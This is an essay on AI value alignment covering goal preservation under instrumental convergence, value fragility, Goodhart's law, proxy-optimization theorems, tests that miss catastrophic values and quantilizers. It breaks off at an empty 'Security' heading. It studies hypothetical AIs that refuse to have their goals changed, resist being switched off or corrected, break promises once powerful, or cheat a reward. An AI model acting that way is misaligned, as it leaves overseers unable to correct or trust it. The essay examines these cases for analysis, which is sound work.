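The cube-maker refuses to change its goal because keeping it is a means to making more cubes. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to refuse such a change. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall, but she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal, so she doesn't seem to be irrational at any time.

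A critic in the paper's online discussion replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows there won't be one unless she presses it. The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that people normally shouldn't deprive themselves of a means they will need, but makes an exception when that means is the goal itself, because Marian no longer has the goal when she fails to achieve it.

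The critic has the stronger argument, because people can act irrationally and still achieve their goals. If Marian poured her paint down the drain and a neighbour unexpectedly brought her some more, she could finish the wall on time, but she would still have been foolish to pour the paint away. It was foolish because of her goal and her beliefs at the time, and she has the same goal when she ignores the button.

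Southan and his co-authors might find support in the view that instrumental rationality only requires people to be consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, an inconsistent agent can satisfy a "wide-scope" requirement of this kind by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Marian drops the end. Critics object that these options don't seem equally rational. Marian could also become consistent by persuading herself that the wall would paint itself, but that would hardly be sensible.

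There may also be no single irrational moment to find. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, someone who puts off writing a book may do nothing foolish on any particular day and still never write it.

To predict what an AI will do, though, we need to know how it chooses, whether or not its choices count as rational. Another participant in the discussion of the timing problem distinguishes two rules. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_now the value the agent gives to states at present, and V_t the value it will give to them at time t. An agent could maximize either

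the expected sum over t of V_now(s_t), or

the expected sum over t of V_t(s_t).

An agent that judges the future by V_now will usually protect its present goal. An agent that uses V_t would want to give itself a very easy goal if it could. Southan replies that the argument assumes neither rule and doesn't predict what agents will do. He agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. The cube-maker, which uses V_now, would therefore still refuse to change its goal.

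Part of the dispute is about what it means to have a goal. Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that turned him into a murderer, because he cared about avoiding murder. Southan thinks an agent can pursue something for its own sake without caring about it in this way. He points out that an AI without well-being couldn't make itself worse off by abandoning a goal, as a person might. An AI with such shallow goals might be easier to correct. But giving up a goal such as making cubes wouldn't by itself give it a reason to start valuing friendship.

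### Would reflection lead different minds to the same values?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether agents with slightly different psychologies would end up with the same values on reflection. He separates this from value fragility, which concerns how bad it would be if their values still differed. Reflection might lead many different agents to the same values, even if any other values would produce a terrible future. Or it might leave them with slightly different values that lead to equally good futures.

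Carlsmith's best guess is that small variations on a single person would often reach the same values. He also wouldn't be surprised if the futures other people would choose on reflection were pretty great by his own standards. No one can test these guesses properly yet because the term "reflection" is too vague.

Suppose all humans would agree after enough reflection. They might agree because they had discovered a moral truth that any good reasoner would find, or because they started from similar places, with bodies that feel pain, childhoods in someone else's care and a need for company. Only the first explanation would give us a reason to expect the cube-maker to agree too. If the second is right, the cube-maker could reason in the same way from a different starting point and reach different values.

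Better evidence would come from a mind with a very different origin that reached human values independently. A language model that endorsed friendship would not qualify, because it learned from human writing. In practice, that training may be an advantage, because the model might start close enough to our values to reach them without discovering any moral truth.

The AI would also have to reflect in a way we would accept. Someone who thinks it's inconsistent to care more about their friends than about strangers could resolve this by caring more about strangers or less about their friends. The AI would also have to actually reflect and then act on its conclusions. An AI making paperclips might prefer something else on reflection, but that wouldn't help us if it never reflected.

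## How much is lost if an AI's values are only slightly wrong?

If an AI won't arrive at human values by reasoning alone, its makers have to give it those values, and they are unlikely to get them exactly right. How much is lost then depends on the kind of mistake and on how hard the AI optimizes. An AI that cared slightly too little about music might produce a wonderful future with less music in it. But if value is fragile, even a small mistake could leave almost nothing worth having.

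### Yudkowsky's claim

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with a detailed and reliable copy of human morals shapes it. He would welcome a future full of strange minds, but he thinks wanting one is itself a human value, and that such a future won't come about unless something that values it works to create it.

Yudkowsky claims that human value has several dimensions, and that losing just one could make the future worthless, though this isn't true of every dimension. A mind with nearly all our values but no boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. Another might be content with only the feeling of discovery or love, as in Nozick's experience machine. A third might make real discoveries in a universe where nobody was conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky states this conclusion more than he argues for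 it in the essay, and says that a full defence would draw on three quarters of his earlier blog posts.

In each of these examples, the AI lacks some value completely. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky sometimes goes further and suggests that subtle changes would be nearly as bad. Yudkowsky expects that if we began to alter an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. This broader claim needs an argument, because many things are still good after a small change, such as a soup with slightly too much salt. The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is a version of Goodhart's law.

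### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, but it applies wherever people pursue a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for what they value. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives examples such as measuring test scores when we care about education and counting steps when we care about health.

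Proxies often work well up to a point. A hospital told to cut waiting times might start by hiring more nurses, which helps patients. Under more pressure, it might turn away people whose treatment would take a long time. Waiting times would keep falling while patients became worse off.

Carlsmith discusses a version of Goodhart's law called *extremal Goodhart*. Two sets of values can agree closely about a limited range of situations. But an AI that is optimizing very hard will search a much larger range of possible futures, most of them unlike anything people have ever had to judge, and the two sets may disagree about those. The future that scores highest by the slightly wrong values might then be no better, by the right values, than one picked at random. That would be a disaster, because nearly all random arrangements of matter contain nothing we care about.

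Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track for many stops and then branch. A utilitarian and a religious believer agree that we should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. But if each could rearrange the universe to suit their theory, the utilitarian might fill it with blissful rats on heroin and the believer with people singing hymns in giant jewelled cubes.

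Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight. It doesn't explain when or why the agreement between two sets of values would break down, and some agreements could hold over a much wider range than others. Mathematical models can help because they let us check what follows from particular assumptions.

### What happens to the values an AI leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled an AI whose goal omits some of the things people value. As Neth explains, the model describes each possible state of the world by n numbers, one for each feature that affects how good the state is. One number might represent how much happiness there is and another how much beauty. The model has four other parts:

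- The *true utility* u depends on all n features and rises whenever any of them rises.
- The *proxy utility* û depends on only k of the features, where k is less than n, and rises with each of those.
- The *cost* c rises with every feature, and a state s is possible only if c(s) ≤ 0. This represents limited resources.
- Each feature has a *lower bound*, which is the least of it that there can be.

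Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an AI moves through possible states toward the highest proxy utility and settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value.

To prove this, suppose the AI has maximized happiness but some beauty is left. Reducing the beauty slightly would free some resources, and using them to produce happiness would increase the proxy utility, so the AI hadn't maximized happiness. This reasoning works however much people value beauty, and it doesn't assume the AI has anything against beauty.

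Neth gives an example with just two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them so that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best possible state has equal amounts of happiness and beauty, about 3.32 each, and a true value of about 6.64. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, for a true value of 6, and an AI then maximizes happiness alone. It can first use spare resources to raise happiness without reducing beauty. After that, it has to give up beauty to get more happiness.

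| Beauty left | Most happiness possible | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

As the AI trades beauty for happiness, true value rises at first, then falls well below its starting point. Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness, while giving up the last adds only 0.08. Beauty counts for nothing in the AI's goal, so the AI makes even this last trade for the small gain in happiness.

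### Would the result be worse than what we have now?

The same AI could also leave the world better than it found it. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, true value begins at 4 and still ends at 4.25. Neth uses this case to criticize *compactness*, the condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used to argue that optimizing a proxy is eventually harmful.

Compactness requires that, for any level of true utility we pick, the set of states that reach it and that we have the resources to create, ignoring the lower bounds, includes its own boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. The example meets this condition because if we kept giving up beauty, we would get less and less happiness in return, so true utility would eventually drop below the level we had picked.

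Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that compactness is equivalent to a worrying property: for any proxy that omits a feature, true utility would fall to any chosen level, however low, if some omitted feature's lower bound were low enough.

Neth's first objection is that lower bounds might not be low. In his example, the world that starts with 2 each of happiness and beauty ends up better off only because beauty can't fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −100, the AI would raise happiness to about 4.32 and true value would fall to about −96. The result therefore depends heavily on how bad a feature's lowest level is. The complete absence of beauty may be tolerable, but if an AI's goal omitted freedom from pain, the lower bound could be extreme agony.

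He also objects that compactness rules out any true utility function that has a minimum. People can reasonably think that there is a limit to how bad the world could be and still expect proxies to fail. To show this, he replaces x + y with

1/(1 + e^−(x + y)),

which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state in the same order as before. Compactness no longer holds, but the AI still eliminates beauty, and a world that started with 3 of each still ends up worse than it began.

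Neth suggests two better conditions. *Minimal balance* holds if, in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. An AI that maximizes the proxy will then miss the best states. *Actual balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually leave us worse off than doing nothing. In the example, minimal balance holds wherever the world starts. Actual balance holds if happiness and beauty start at 3 but not if they start at 2, because a world without beauty can reach 4.25.

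Actual balance seems plausible for at least some core values. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes the number of papers it publishes. Accepting slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them might be worthwhile, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all significance. Many people would likewise say that no amount of wealth or health would make up for nobody having a friend. A hedonist would disagree if the friendless people were happy enough, so whether actual balance holds depends partly on which values are final.

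Even where actual balance holds, it doesn't establish value fragility, because it shows that the final state is worse than today but not by how much. By Neth's second utility function, the world with 3 of each scores about 0.998 and the world without beauty scores about 0.986, which is a loss but far from the loss of nearly everything. The theorem also describes only the final state, and Neth notes that we can't tell how quickly things would get worse without knowing more about how the AI moves from state to state.

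### Do values add up or multiply?

Yudkowsky's examples are more extreme than Neth's because the values in them combine differently. In Neth's example, happiness is just as good without beauty. But consciousness seems to multiply the value of art instead of adding to it, so a universe of art that no one will ever be conscious of seems to have no value.

Suppose the true value of Neth's world were x × y. A world with 3 of each would be worth 9, and the AI that maximized happiness would reduce its value to 0. The world with 2 of each, which gained slightly when we added the two values, would also fall to 0. The AI and the limits on its resources are the same whether we add or multiply.

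*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* distinguishes values that need only limited resources from values that can use any amount. If the total value of a vast future is the sum of these values, the limited ones would contribute little to it, so an AI could perhaps leave them out without much loss. But if the limited values multiply the others, leaving them out would greatly reduce the total.

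Value fragility is therefore partly a claim about ethics. People who think repeated pleasure is worth somewhat less than a varied life, but still a lot, should expect to lose less from an AI that ignores variety than people who think repetition makes the pleasure worthless. Carlsmith reports that some of his friends would be content with a universe of repeated bliss, or with experiences that had no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standards, these futures would be nearly worthless.

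### Mistakes that pass a test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied how strict a test of an AI's values would have to be to catch misalignment before developers use the AI. In their model, researchers train an AI, compare its values with human values, and let it optimize the world if the two are close enough. Cross and colleagues call the AI's values *catastrophic* if unlimited optimization would reduce expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever optimization method the AI used.

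In one model, the world has a finite number of states, and people and the AI each score every state from 0 to 1. The AI passes a test if it disagrees with people about no more than a certain share of the states. If people don't consider any state perfect, a catastrophic AI can pass every such test except one that allows no disagreement. A single mistake is enough if the AI gives a perfect score to one of the worst states.

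Their example is an AI that controls two railway switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| What the trains do | Human score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One optimizer that Cross and colleagues describe starts with a probability for each outcome, multiplies it by e^(k × AI's score), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number k measures optimizing power. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, human value averages 0.50 when k is 0, 0.26 when k is 10, and less than 0.01 when k is 50. If the one wrong number in the AI's table were corrected, the average would instead rise to 0.87 when k is 10.

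A railway with 30 two-way switches has more than a billion possible settings, and scoring one of them wrongly could be enough to cause a crash. Testing nearly all the settings would not rule this out.

The test can be less strict if people consider many states perfect. As long as human scores take at least three different values, a catastrophic AI must be wrong about every perfect state as well as one of the worst. If 99 out of 1,000 states are perfect, that takes 100 mistakes. But an AI that made only one mistake could still be dangerous. If it gave perfect scores to the 99 perfect states and to one disaster, it would have no reason to avoid the disaster.

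In the second kind of world, states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. The AI passes if it is unlikely to disagree with people by more than a small amount in a random sample of states. However small the allowed disagreement and its probability are, some catastrophic AI can pass. The proof starts from human values and adds a thin spike at the worst state, so that the AI gives a top score to that state and to almost nothing else that people dislike. If the spike covers a millionth of all states, a test of 1,000 random states will miss it 99.9% of the time. An AI that examined only a few thousand states would probably miss it too, but one with unlimited optimization would always find it.

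These theorems prove that catastrophic values could pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spike as not particularly natural. To estimate the likelihood, we would need to know how probable training makes each possible set of values. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which might make strange spikes rare. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody knows which language fits what happens inside a trained network.

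### The right values in the wrong proportions

In the third case that Cross and colleagues consider, an AI's score rises with everything that people value, but the AI may weigh those things differently than people do. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It might buy the cheapest ingredients and serve a huge number of meals that nobody enjoys.

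In this case, the AI will reach a state in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Economists call the set of such states the *Pareto frontier*. But the frontier may contain both excellent and terrible states. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible amounts of each attribute are limited, then for every state on the frontier, some AI that values all the right attributes would choose it. The worst outcome such an AI could produce is therefore the worst state on the frontier.

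Suppose a and b are two things that people value, true value is 2a + b, and the AI's value is a + 2b. Neither a nor b can be negative. How much this difference costs depends on what combinations are possible:

- If a + b can be at most 5, the AI chooses a = 0 and b = 5. True value is 5, when it could have been 10.
- If a² + b² can be at most 25, the AI chooses a ≈ 2.2 and b ≈ 4.5. True value is about 8.9, when it could have been about 11.2.

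The AI's values are equally wrong in both cases, but people lose half of the possible value in the first and a fifth in the second. In the first case, gaining a unit of b always means giving up one unit of a, so the AI gives up a completely. In the second, each extra unit of b means giving up more of a than the last, so the AI keeps some of a. An AI that cared only about b would choose a = 0 and b = 5 in both cases, leaving a true value of 5. When the limits are curved like this, an AI that cares a little about something can preserve quite a lot of it.

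Some mistakes don't matter at all. An AI that maximized 3a + 2b would underrate a, but if a + b can be at most 5, it would still choose a = 5 and b = 0, which is what people want.

The outcome would be catastrophic in Cross and colleagues' full sense only if the frontier included the worst state of all. They point out that this is possible only if there is some state such that no other state is better or worse than it on every attribute, and they think real sets of possibilities are unlikely to have this shape. An AI with the right values in the wrong proportions could still do great harm, but it is less likely to produce the worst possible world.

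### Few mistakes or small ones?

In the railway example, the AI is right about three outcomes and as wrong as possible about the fourth. We could call its values slightly wrong because they contain only one mistake. But "slightly wrong" could also mean that the AI is never very wrong about anything, in which case the result is much more reassuring.

Suppose we and an AI each score possible futures from 0 to 100, and the AI's score never differs from ours by more than 1. If we give the best possible future 90, the AI gives it at least 89. The AI will choose a different future only if it gives that one at least 89 too, which means we would give it at least 88. In general, if the AI's scores are never off by more than ε and it optimizes them perfectly, we lose at most 2ε, however powerful the AI is.

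This is consistent with the earlier theorems. Omitting beauty causes a small error in futures with little beauty and a large one in futures full of it. The spike in the continuous world causes an enormous error in very few states. In both cases the AI passes over futures it badly underrates or chooses one it badly overrates.

The difficulty is ensuring that the errors are small everywhere. Developers can check an AI's judgement only in cases they think of, and a very capable AI could bring about futures that no one has thought of. It would also choose the future it scored highest, which is more likely than most to have been scored too high. Employers have a similar problem when they hire whichever of 500 applicants has the most impressive CV. CVs may be a fair guide to most applicants but still be misleading about the top applicant, who might have invented their qualifications.

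### Would an AI forget something important?

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that mistakes in an AI's values would be as drastic as Yudkowsky's examples. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, she points out that his examples involve someone writing a definition of what is good and forgetting something like boredom or consciousness. Modern AI systems learn from examples instead. Someone describing a human face in words might forget nostrils, but a system trained on many photographs of faces is unlikely to produce a face without them. An AI that learned about human flourishing similarly might get some details wrong without missing anything essential.

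Grace also thinks people could write a much better description if, for example, a hundred of them spent a hundred years on it and recorded everything that went wrong with earlier drafts. She accepts that neither method would capture human values exactly, but she isn't convinced that even the smallest gap would mean losing everything.

The comparison with faces is a good reply to the worry that AI systems can't learn complicated concepts, but it is less clear what it shows about a powerful optimizer. A program that generates faces produces images similar to those it has seen. We could instead take a program that recognizes faces and search for the image it scores as most face-like. When researchers search for images that most strongly activate part of a recognition network, they often get noise that looks like nothing in particular. Someone replying to Grace predicted that a maximizer would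 similarly find and exploit "bugs" in its own model of human morality. So even if an AI had a very good idea of what flourishing usually looks like, we could still have reason to worry about the future it rated most highly.

How fragile our values are therefore depends partly on how an AI acts on what it has learned. The same inaccurate idea of flourishing could be harmless in an AI that proposes ordinary improvements but fatal in one that searches every possible future for the highest score. People who disagree about value fragility may agree about how accurately an AI would learn human values but disagree about what it would do with them.

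Grace also doubts whether the mistakes would be permanent. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if one AI suddenly takes over the world and keeps its values forever. If AI instead gains influence gradually, people could adjust existing systems and build new ones. We would then need to compare how fast people can correct AI systems with how fast those systems gain influence.

She notes that many people and organizations already have aims that conflict with the common good. A company might gain by polluting a river, for example, but laws and public pressure push it to behave better. She finds this alarming, but doesn't think it's obvious that slightly misaligned AI would make it worse. Even if the AI's values became permanent, people might by then have improved them enough to get a wondrous future, if not the best one. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on people noticing mistakes in time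 and on AI systems allowing them to be corrected.

### Would a real AI optimize that hard?

The argument for value fragility seems to apply to people as well as machines, since, as Carlsmith observes, extremal Goodhart isn't limited to differences between humans and AI. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure would want different things if each could redesign the universe. If every small difference were fatal, almost nobody could trust anyone else with that much power. You couldn't even trust your future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change your values a little.

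If other people's ideal futures would be as good as Carlsmith expects, some differences in values don't ruin the future, and an AI's values might also differ from ours without ruining it. But an AI lacks much of what humans have in common, so the human case is only limited reassurance about AI.

He also questions some assumptions behind the pessimistic view, including that some agent will eventually optimize the whole reachable universe as hard as possible. Human history offers little evidence about this, because no person has ever been in a position to do it. Whether extreme optimization is necessary for disaster depends on how different the AI's values are from ours. An AI that values only paperclips has no use for friendship, even if it pursues paperclips half-heartedly. But suppose an AI wants to help people and counts someone as helped whenever they sincerely say thank you. In ordinary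 life, this AI would fix people's boilers and teach them to read. Its mistake would become a disaster only if it could choose among much stranger options, such as altering people's brains to make them grateful for everything.

An AI might also have values that don't reward extreme optimization. It might get 99% of what it wants from the resources of one small town and care little about the rest of the universe. Such an AI would have less reason to take other resources, but it might still have some, as with Bostrom's AI that wants only 32 paperclips. A future shaped by many AIs might also involve less extreme optimization, but it's possible that none of them would value what we do.

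People could also let an AI optimize for a while and stop it when things start to get worse. In Neth's example, a world with 2 of each could reach a true value of 6 before the AI began to sacrifice beauty. Neth finds this strategy plausible but points out that people would have to know whether true value is rising or falling. If they could measure that reliably, they would have less need for a proxy. Some harm might appear only years later, or be hard to distinguish from harm with other causes. The AI would also have to let people switch it off.

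### Choosing a good option instead of the best one

An AI could instead be built to optimize less. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design, the *quantilizer*, in a paper announced in *New paper* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The paper's abstract describes an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. An AI that maximized its profits would cause a crash if that made the most money.

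A quantilizer starts with a set of actions that are fairly safe on the whole, such as those a human trader might take, and the probability that the trader would take each one. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random. If q is 1, it imitates the trader. As q gets smaller, it behaves more like a maximizer.

Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the most profitable one crashes the market. The trader picks that plan 0.1% of the time, and a maximizer always picks it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so it causes a crash 1% of the time. In general, a quantilizer is never more than 1/q times as likely as the human to take any action. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the human's, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. According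 to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the highest expected score possible for an AI that is never more than 1/q times as likely as the human to take any action.

This guarantee covers only plans whose unseen effects are harmful or neutral. If a trader's plans also have unseen benefits, these might offset the harms on average across the trader's plans, even if the most profitable plans are mostly harmful. Small risks also accumulate. A quantilizer with an independent 1% risk of causing a crash with each decision would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one in 100 decisions, compared with about 10% for the human.

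Cross and colleagues suggest that designs like this might be easier to control or redirect when people discover a mistake in an AI's values. But a quantilizer is safest when it stays close to what people would do anyway. If people wanted it to cure a disease that no researcher has been able to cure, they might have to set q low enough for it to choose a plan a human would come up with only once in a trillion attempts. Under the guarantee, it could then be up to a trillion times as likely as a human to choose a disastrous plan.

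## Which particular human values would an AI with its own goals fail to share?

Leaving out a value altogether can do far more damage than weighing it slightly wrongly, so we need to know which human values an AI would be likely to lack. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, give an argument that applies to most of human psychology. Human feelings often serve useful functions, which a capable AI would also have to perform. But there are usually other ways to perform them, so we should expect an AI to do so without having the feelings. This argument is stronger for some values than for others, even before we consider what an AI might pick up from human writing.

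### Curiosity

A raccoon that fiddles with a sealed container in the rubbish may find food, and people investigate unfamiliar things for similar reasons. Human curiosity also includes enjoying discovery, valuing knowledge one will never use, and perhaps even liking the raccoon for being curious too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could learn without this enjoyment, because an agent can also investigate something after calculating that it is worth the effort.

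The quantity it calculates is called the *value of information*. In a simple version, the AI multiplies the probability of each possible answer by the benefit of knowing it, adds up the results, and subtracts the value of the resources used to find out. Suppose the AI notices a discoloured patch of ground. There is a 10% chance that something worth 20 lies underneath, and digging uses resources worth 1. Digging gains 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 on average, so the AI digs. If the chance were only 2%, digging would lose 0.6 on average, so the AI wouldn't dig.

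Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that nobody knows in advance the odds that an investigation will pay off, and that people make some of their best discoveries by poking at things for no reason. They reply that our sense of what is worth poking at comes from experience, much of it our ancestors'. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes almost anyone curious. Discoloured ground makes people slightly curious, and nobody wonders each morning why their hand is still attached to their wrist. An AI could study past cases in which idle investigation paid off and adopt a policy of always checking on squawks but digging up discoloured ground only when that takes little effort.

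Such a policy might even work better than curiosity, which evolved long before science. For a long time, the explanation that Thor throws lightning bolts satisfied people's curiosity. Students today often find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful.

An AI with its own goals could know more about the stars than all astronomers combined and still have no interest in knowing things for their own sake. It would have no reason to finish a murder mystery, which people stay up late to do even though learning who did it has no practical use.

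Training might still produce an AI that is curious for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that rewarding an AI for exploring could give it a drive to explore, but they think it might later replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. This is doubtful, because an AI that loved puzzles wouldn't consider the time it spent on them wasted. An agent judges a change to its values by the values it already has, as their own example of the titanium-cube pill implies. They allow for this in a footnote, which exempts AIs that prefer to learn in an emotional way.

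Even a curious AI might not be curious about us. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that an AI that valued interesting things could almost certainly make something more interesting out of the matter and energy that humans use. If it did find humans the most fascinating thing possible, that would probably be worse. An entomologist fascinated by beetles may pin them in a drawer. An AI that valued us as historical relics might likewise keep only our preserved brains, or a file recording how our atoms were arranged.

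### Novelty and boredom

Boredom makes people stop repeating the same thing and try something new. An agent that never tried anything new could miss a much better way of doing things, so any capable AI needs some substitute for boredom. Decision theorists study this problem as the trade-off between *exploration* (trying options to see how good they are) and *exploitation* (using the best option found so far). Suppose a machine has ten levers that pay different amounts on average, and a player has 1,000 pulls. The player could avoid settling on one lever too early by trying each 20 times, but would then pull whichever paid best for all 800 remaining pulls.

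Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the same thing on a larger scale. In their example, a superintelligence controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It can't calculate the ideal recipe, so it spends the first million years trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice, and uses up one galaxy in the process. When further improvements become too small to matter, it turns all the other galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time. They don't expect a real AI to be obsessed with cheesecake, but the example shows how an AI could explore extremely thoroughly and still produce a monotonous future.

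The cheesecake eater's score is the total tastiness of all the cheesecakes it eats. If the best recipe scores 100 and the second best 99.9, each switch to the second for the sake of variety lowers the total by 0.1, so eating the same cheesecake every time isn't a mistake. The eater would know that a person would be bored, but this wouldn't affect its score. The supplement's *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?* calls fun "a contingent fact of our biology and ancestry". Even an AI that did get bored might be bored by different things than we are.

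The example assumes that the best recipe stays the best. An AI with rivals who kept inventing things would have to keep exploring, perhaps forever, and its behavior might look lively from outside. But it would try new things only where they might help it achieve its goals, whereas people want new songs even when the old ones are just as good.

### Happiness and pain

Yudkowsky and Soares think pain probably began as a reflex that pulled a limb away from whatever was damaging it, perhaps without involving a brain. Animals later evolved a general signal meaning roughly "don't do that again". In people, this signal became connected to prediction, so just thinking about touching a hot stove feels bad. They describe human intelligence as layered over a mammalian brain and a reptilian one, a picture they admit may be old-fashioned and which many neuroscientists reject. Their conclusion requires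 only that there be some other way to learn from mistakes, so it doesn't depend on this history.

Some tasks clearly don't require feelings. The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human without being happy when it wins or sad when it loses. A more general planner could choose actions by their expected utility, as in the penicillin example. If the result were worse than expected, it would correct its predictions and choose differently next time, without also needing a painful feeling.

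An AI that gave happiness no weight would have no reason to make anyone happy. Telling it how pleasant happiness is would not persuade it, for the reason illustrated by the titanium-cube pill. Whether such an AI could be happy itself is a separate question that depends on whether it would be conscious.

An AI that did value feeling good might still not value any of the things that make people feel good. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why it would make its pleasure depend on discovering things when it could keep its pleasure at the maximum all the time. They compare this with a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. The drug wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries, and someone who got addicted might stand in the car park opening and closing the door. Most people get their happiness from things like friends, food and music, and an AI could share our liking for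 happiness but get rid of all of these.

The case that an AI would lack happiness isn't conclusive, because developers train AI systems with rewards, which play part of the role that pleasure plays in animals. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the similarity but doubt that training would produce the centralized system of pleasure and pain that humans have, or that an AI would keep such a system once it started to reflect. Both doubts are reasonable, but nobody knows enough about what training produces in very advanced systems to be confident about either.

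### Friendship

Yudkowsky and Soares say they could tell the same story about friendship, but they don't tell it. It would presumably start with friends helping each other through hard times. An AI could get this help by recording who had helped it before, estimating who would do so again, and signing contracts with them.

In *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies well-being, describes the ideal friendship as one in which two people are close, enjoy doing things together, and each care about the other for that person's own sake. Two AIs with a contract might share activities and even enjoy them. But if each kept to the contract only for what it got out of it, neither would care about the other for the other's own sake.

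A better argument for expecting affection in other minds is that it makes loyalty far more believable than a promise does. An ally who constantly recalculates whether you are worth helping will leave when you fall seriously ill and most need help, while a friend who loves you will probably stay. But machines might have other ways to make their loyalty believable, such as letting their allies inspect their code.

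Human affection may also depend on biological details that an AI wouldn't have. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that one part of the brain learns during a person's life, while genes specify the workings of another part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. On this hypothesis, friendship, love and the sense of fairness all grow out of innate drives in the second part. If so, a mind with only the learning part wouldn't acquire those drives just by becoming better at learning, though this doesn't rule out some other route to friendship.

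### Fairness and honour

People sometimes keep a promise even when nobody would find out if they broke it. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the standard explanation that a good reputation is useful to anyone who deals with the same people repeatedly. Natural selection would have had trouble producing genes that made people keep promises only when their reputation was at stake. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve, and people feel it even when cheating would benefit them.

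An AI that could work out when its reputation mattered would not need this general dislike. It might keep an agreement with a supplier it needed next year but break one with a supplier it would never need again. Most of the time, its behaviour would be hard to tell apart from honour. The difference would appear once the AI was powerful enough that it no longer needed a good reputation.

Humans, too, often break promises to people who can no longer enforce them. Promises exist in nearly every known culture, but keeping them to strangers is not universal. European colonists broke treaties with some Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares note that other colonists mostly kept their treaties, and that many rulers have generously rewarded foreign supporters. In at least some of these cases, people probably kept their word because they valued doing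 so. An AI that lacked this value would keep a promise only when it had a practical reason to.

### Beauty and humour

A sense of beauty is also useful. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that mathematicians use it to find new results, and that musical taste helps people coordinate and remember things. But a mathematician's taste is useful because it helps them predict which ideas will lead to results, and an AI could make such predictions without finding anything beautiful. It might also develop its own taste that was just as useful but not shared by any human.

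The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested a simple goal that would lead an AI to create art and do science. According to a participant in the online discussion *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, he proposed rewarding an AI for getting better at compressing the data from its senses. To compress data is to describe it more briefly, usually by finding a pattern in it. Newton's laws compress many observations of planets, and a listener who begins to hear the structure in a fugue can remember it more easily.

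Yudkowsky replied that an AI could do far better by cheating. It could build a device that encrypts an endless string of zeros. The output would look random, so the AI would have to store every digit. Then the device would reveal the key, and the AI could replace the whole record with a very short description, a larger improvement than any fugue offers. Art and science might achieve this goal better than doing nothing, but they are nowhere near the best ways to do it. Schmidhuber's mistake is easy to make, because when people look for ways to achieve a goal, they tend to think of things they already like.

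Scientists still disagree about what humour evolved to do. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that it depends on specific accidents of human prehistory, which another mind would be unlikely to repeat. One could object that if we don't know what humour does, we can't be sure an AI could do without it. But even if laughter, for example, rewards people for noticing that they had assumed something false, an AI could check its assumptions without finding any of them funny. It might have some distant equivalent of a sense of humour, though not one that people would recognize.

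### Security

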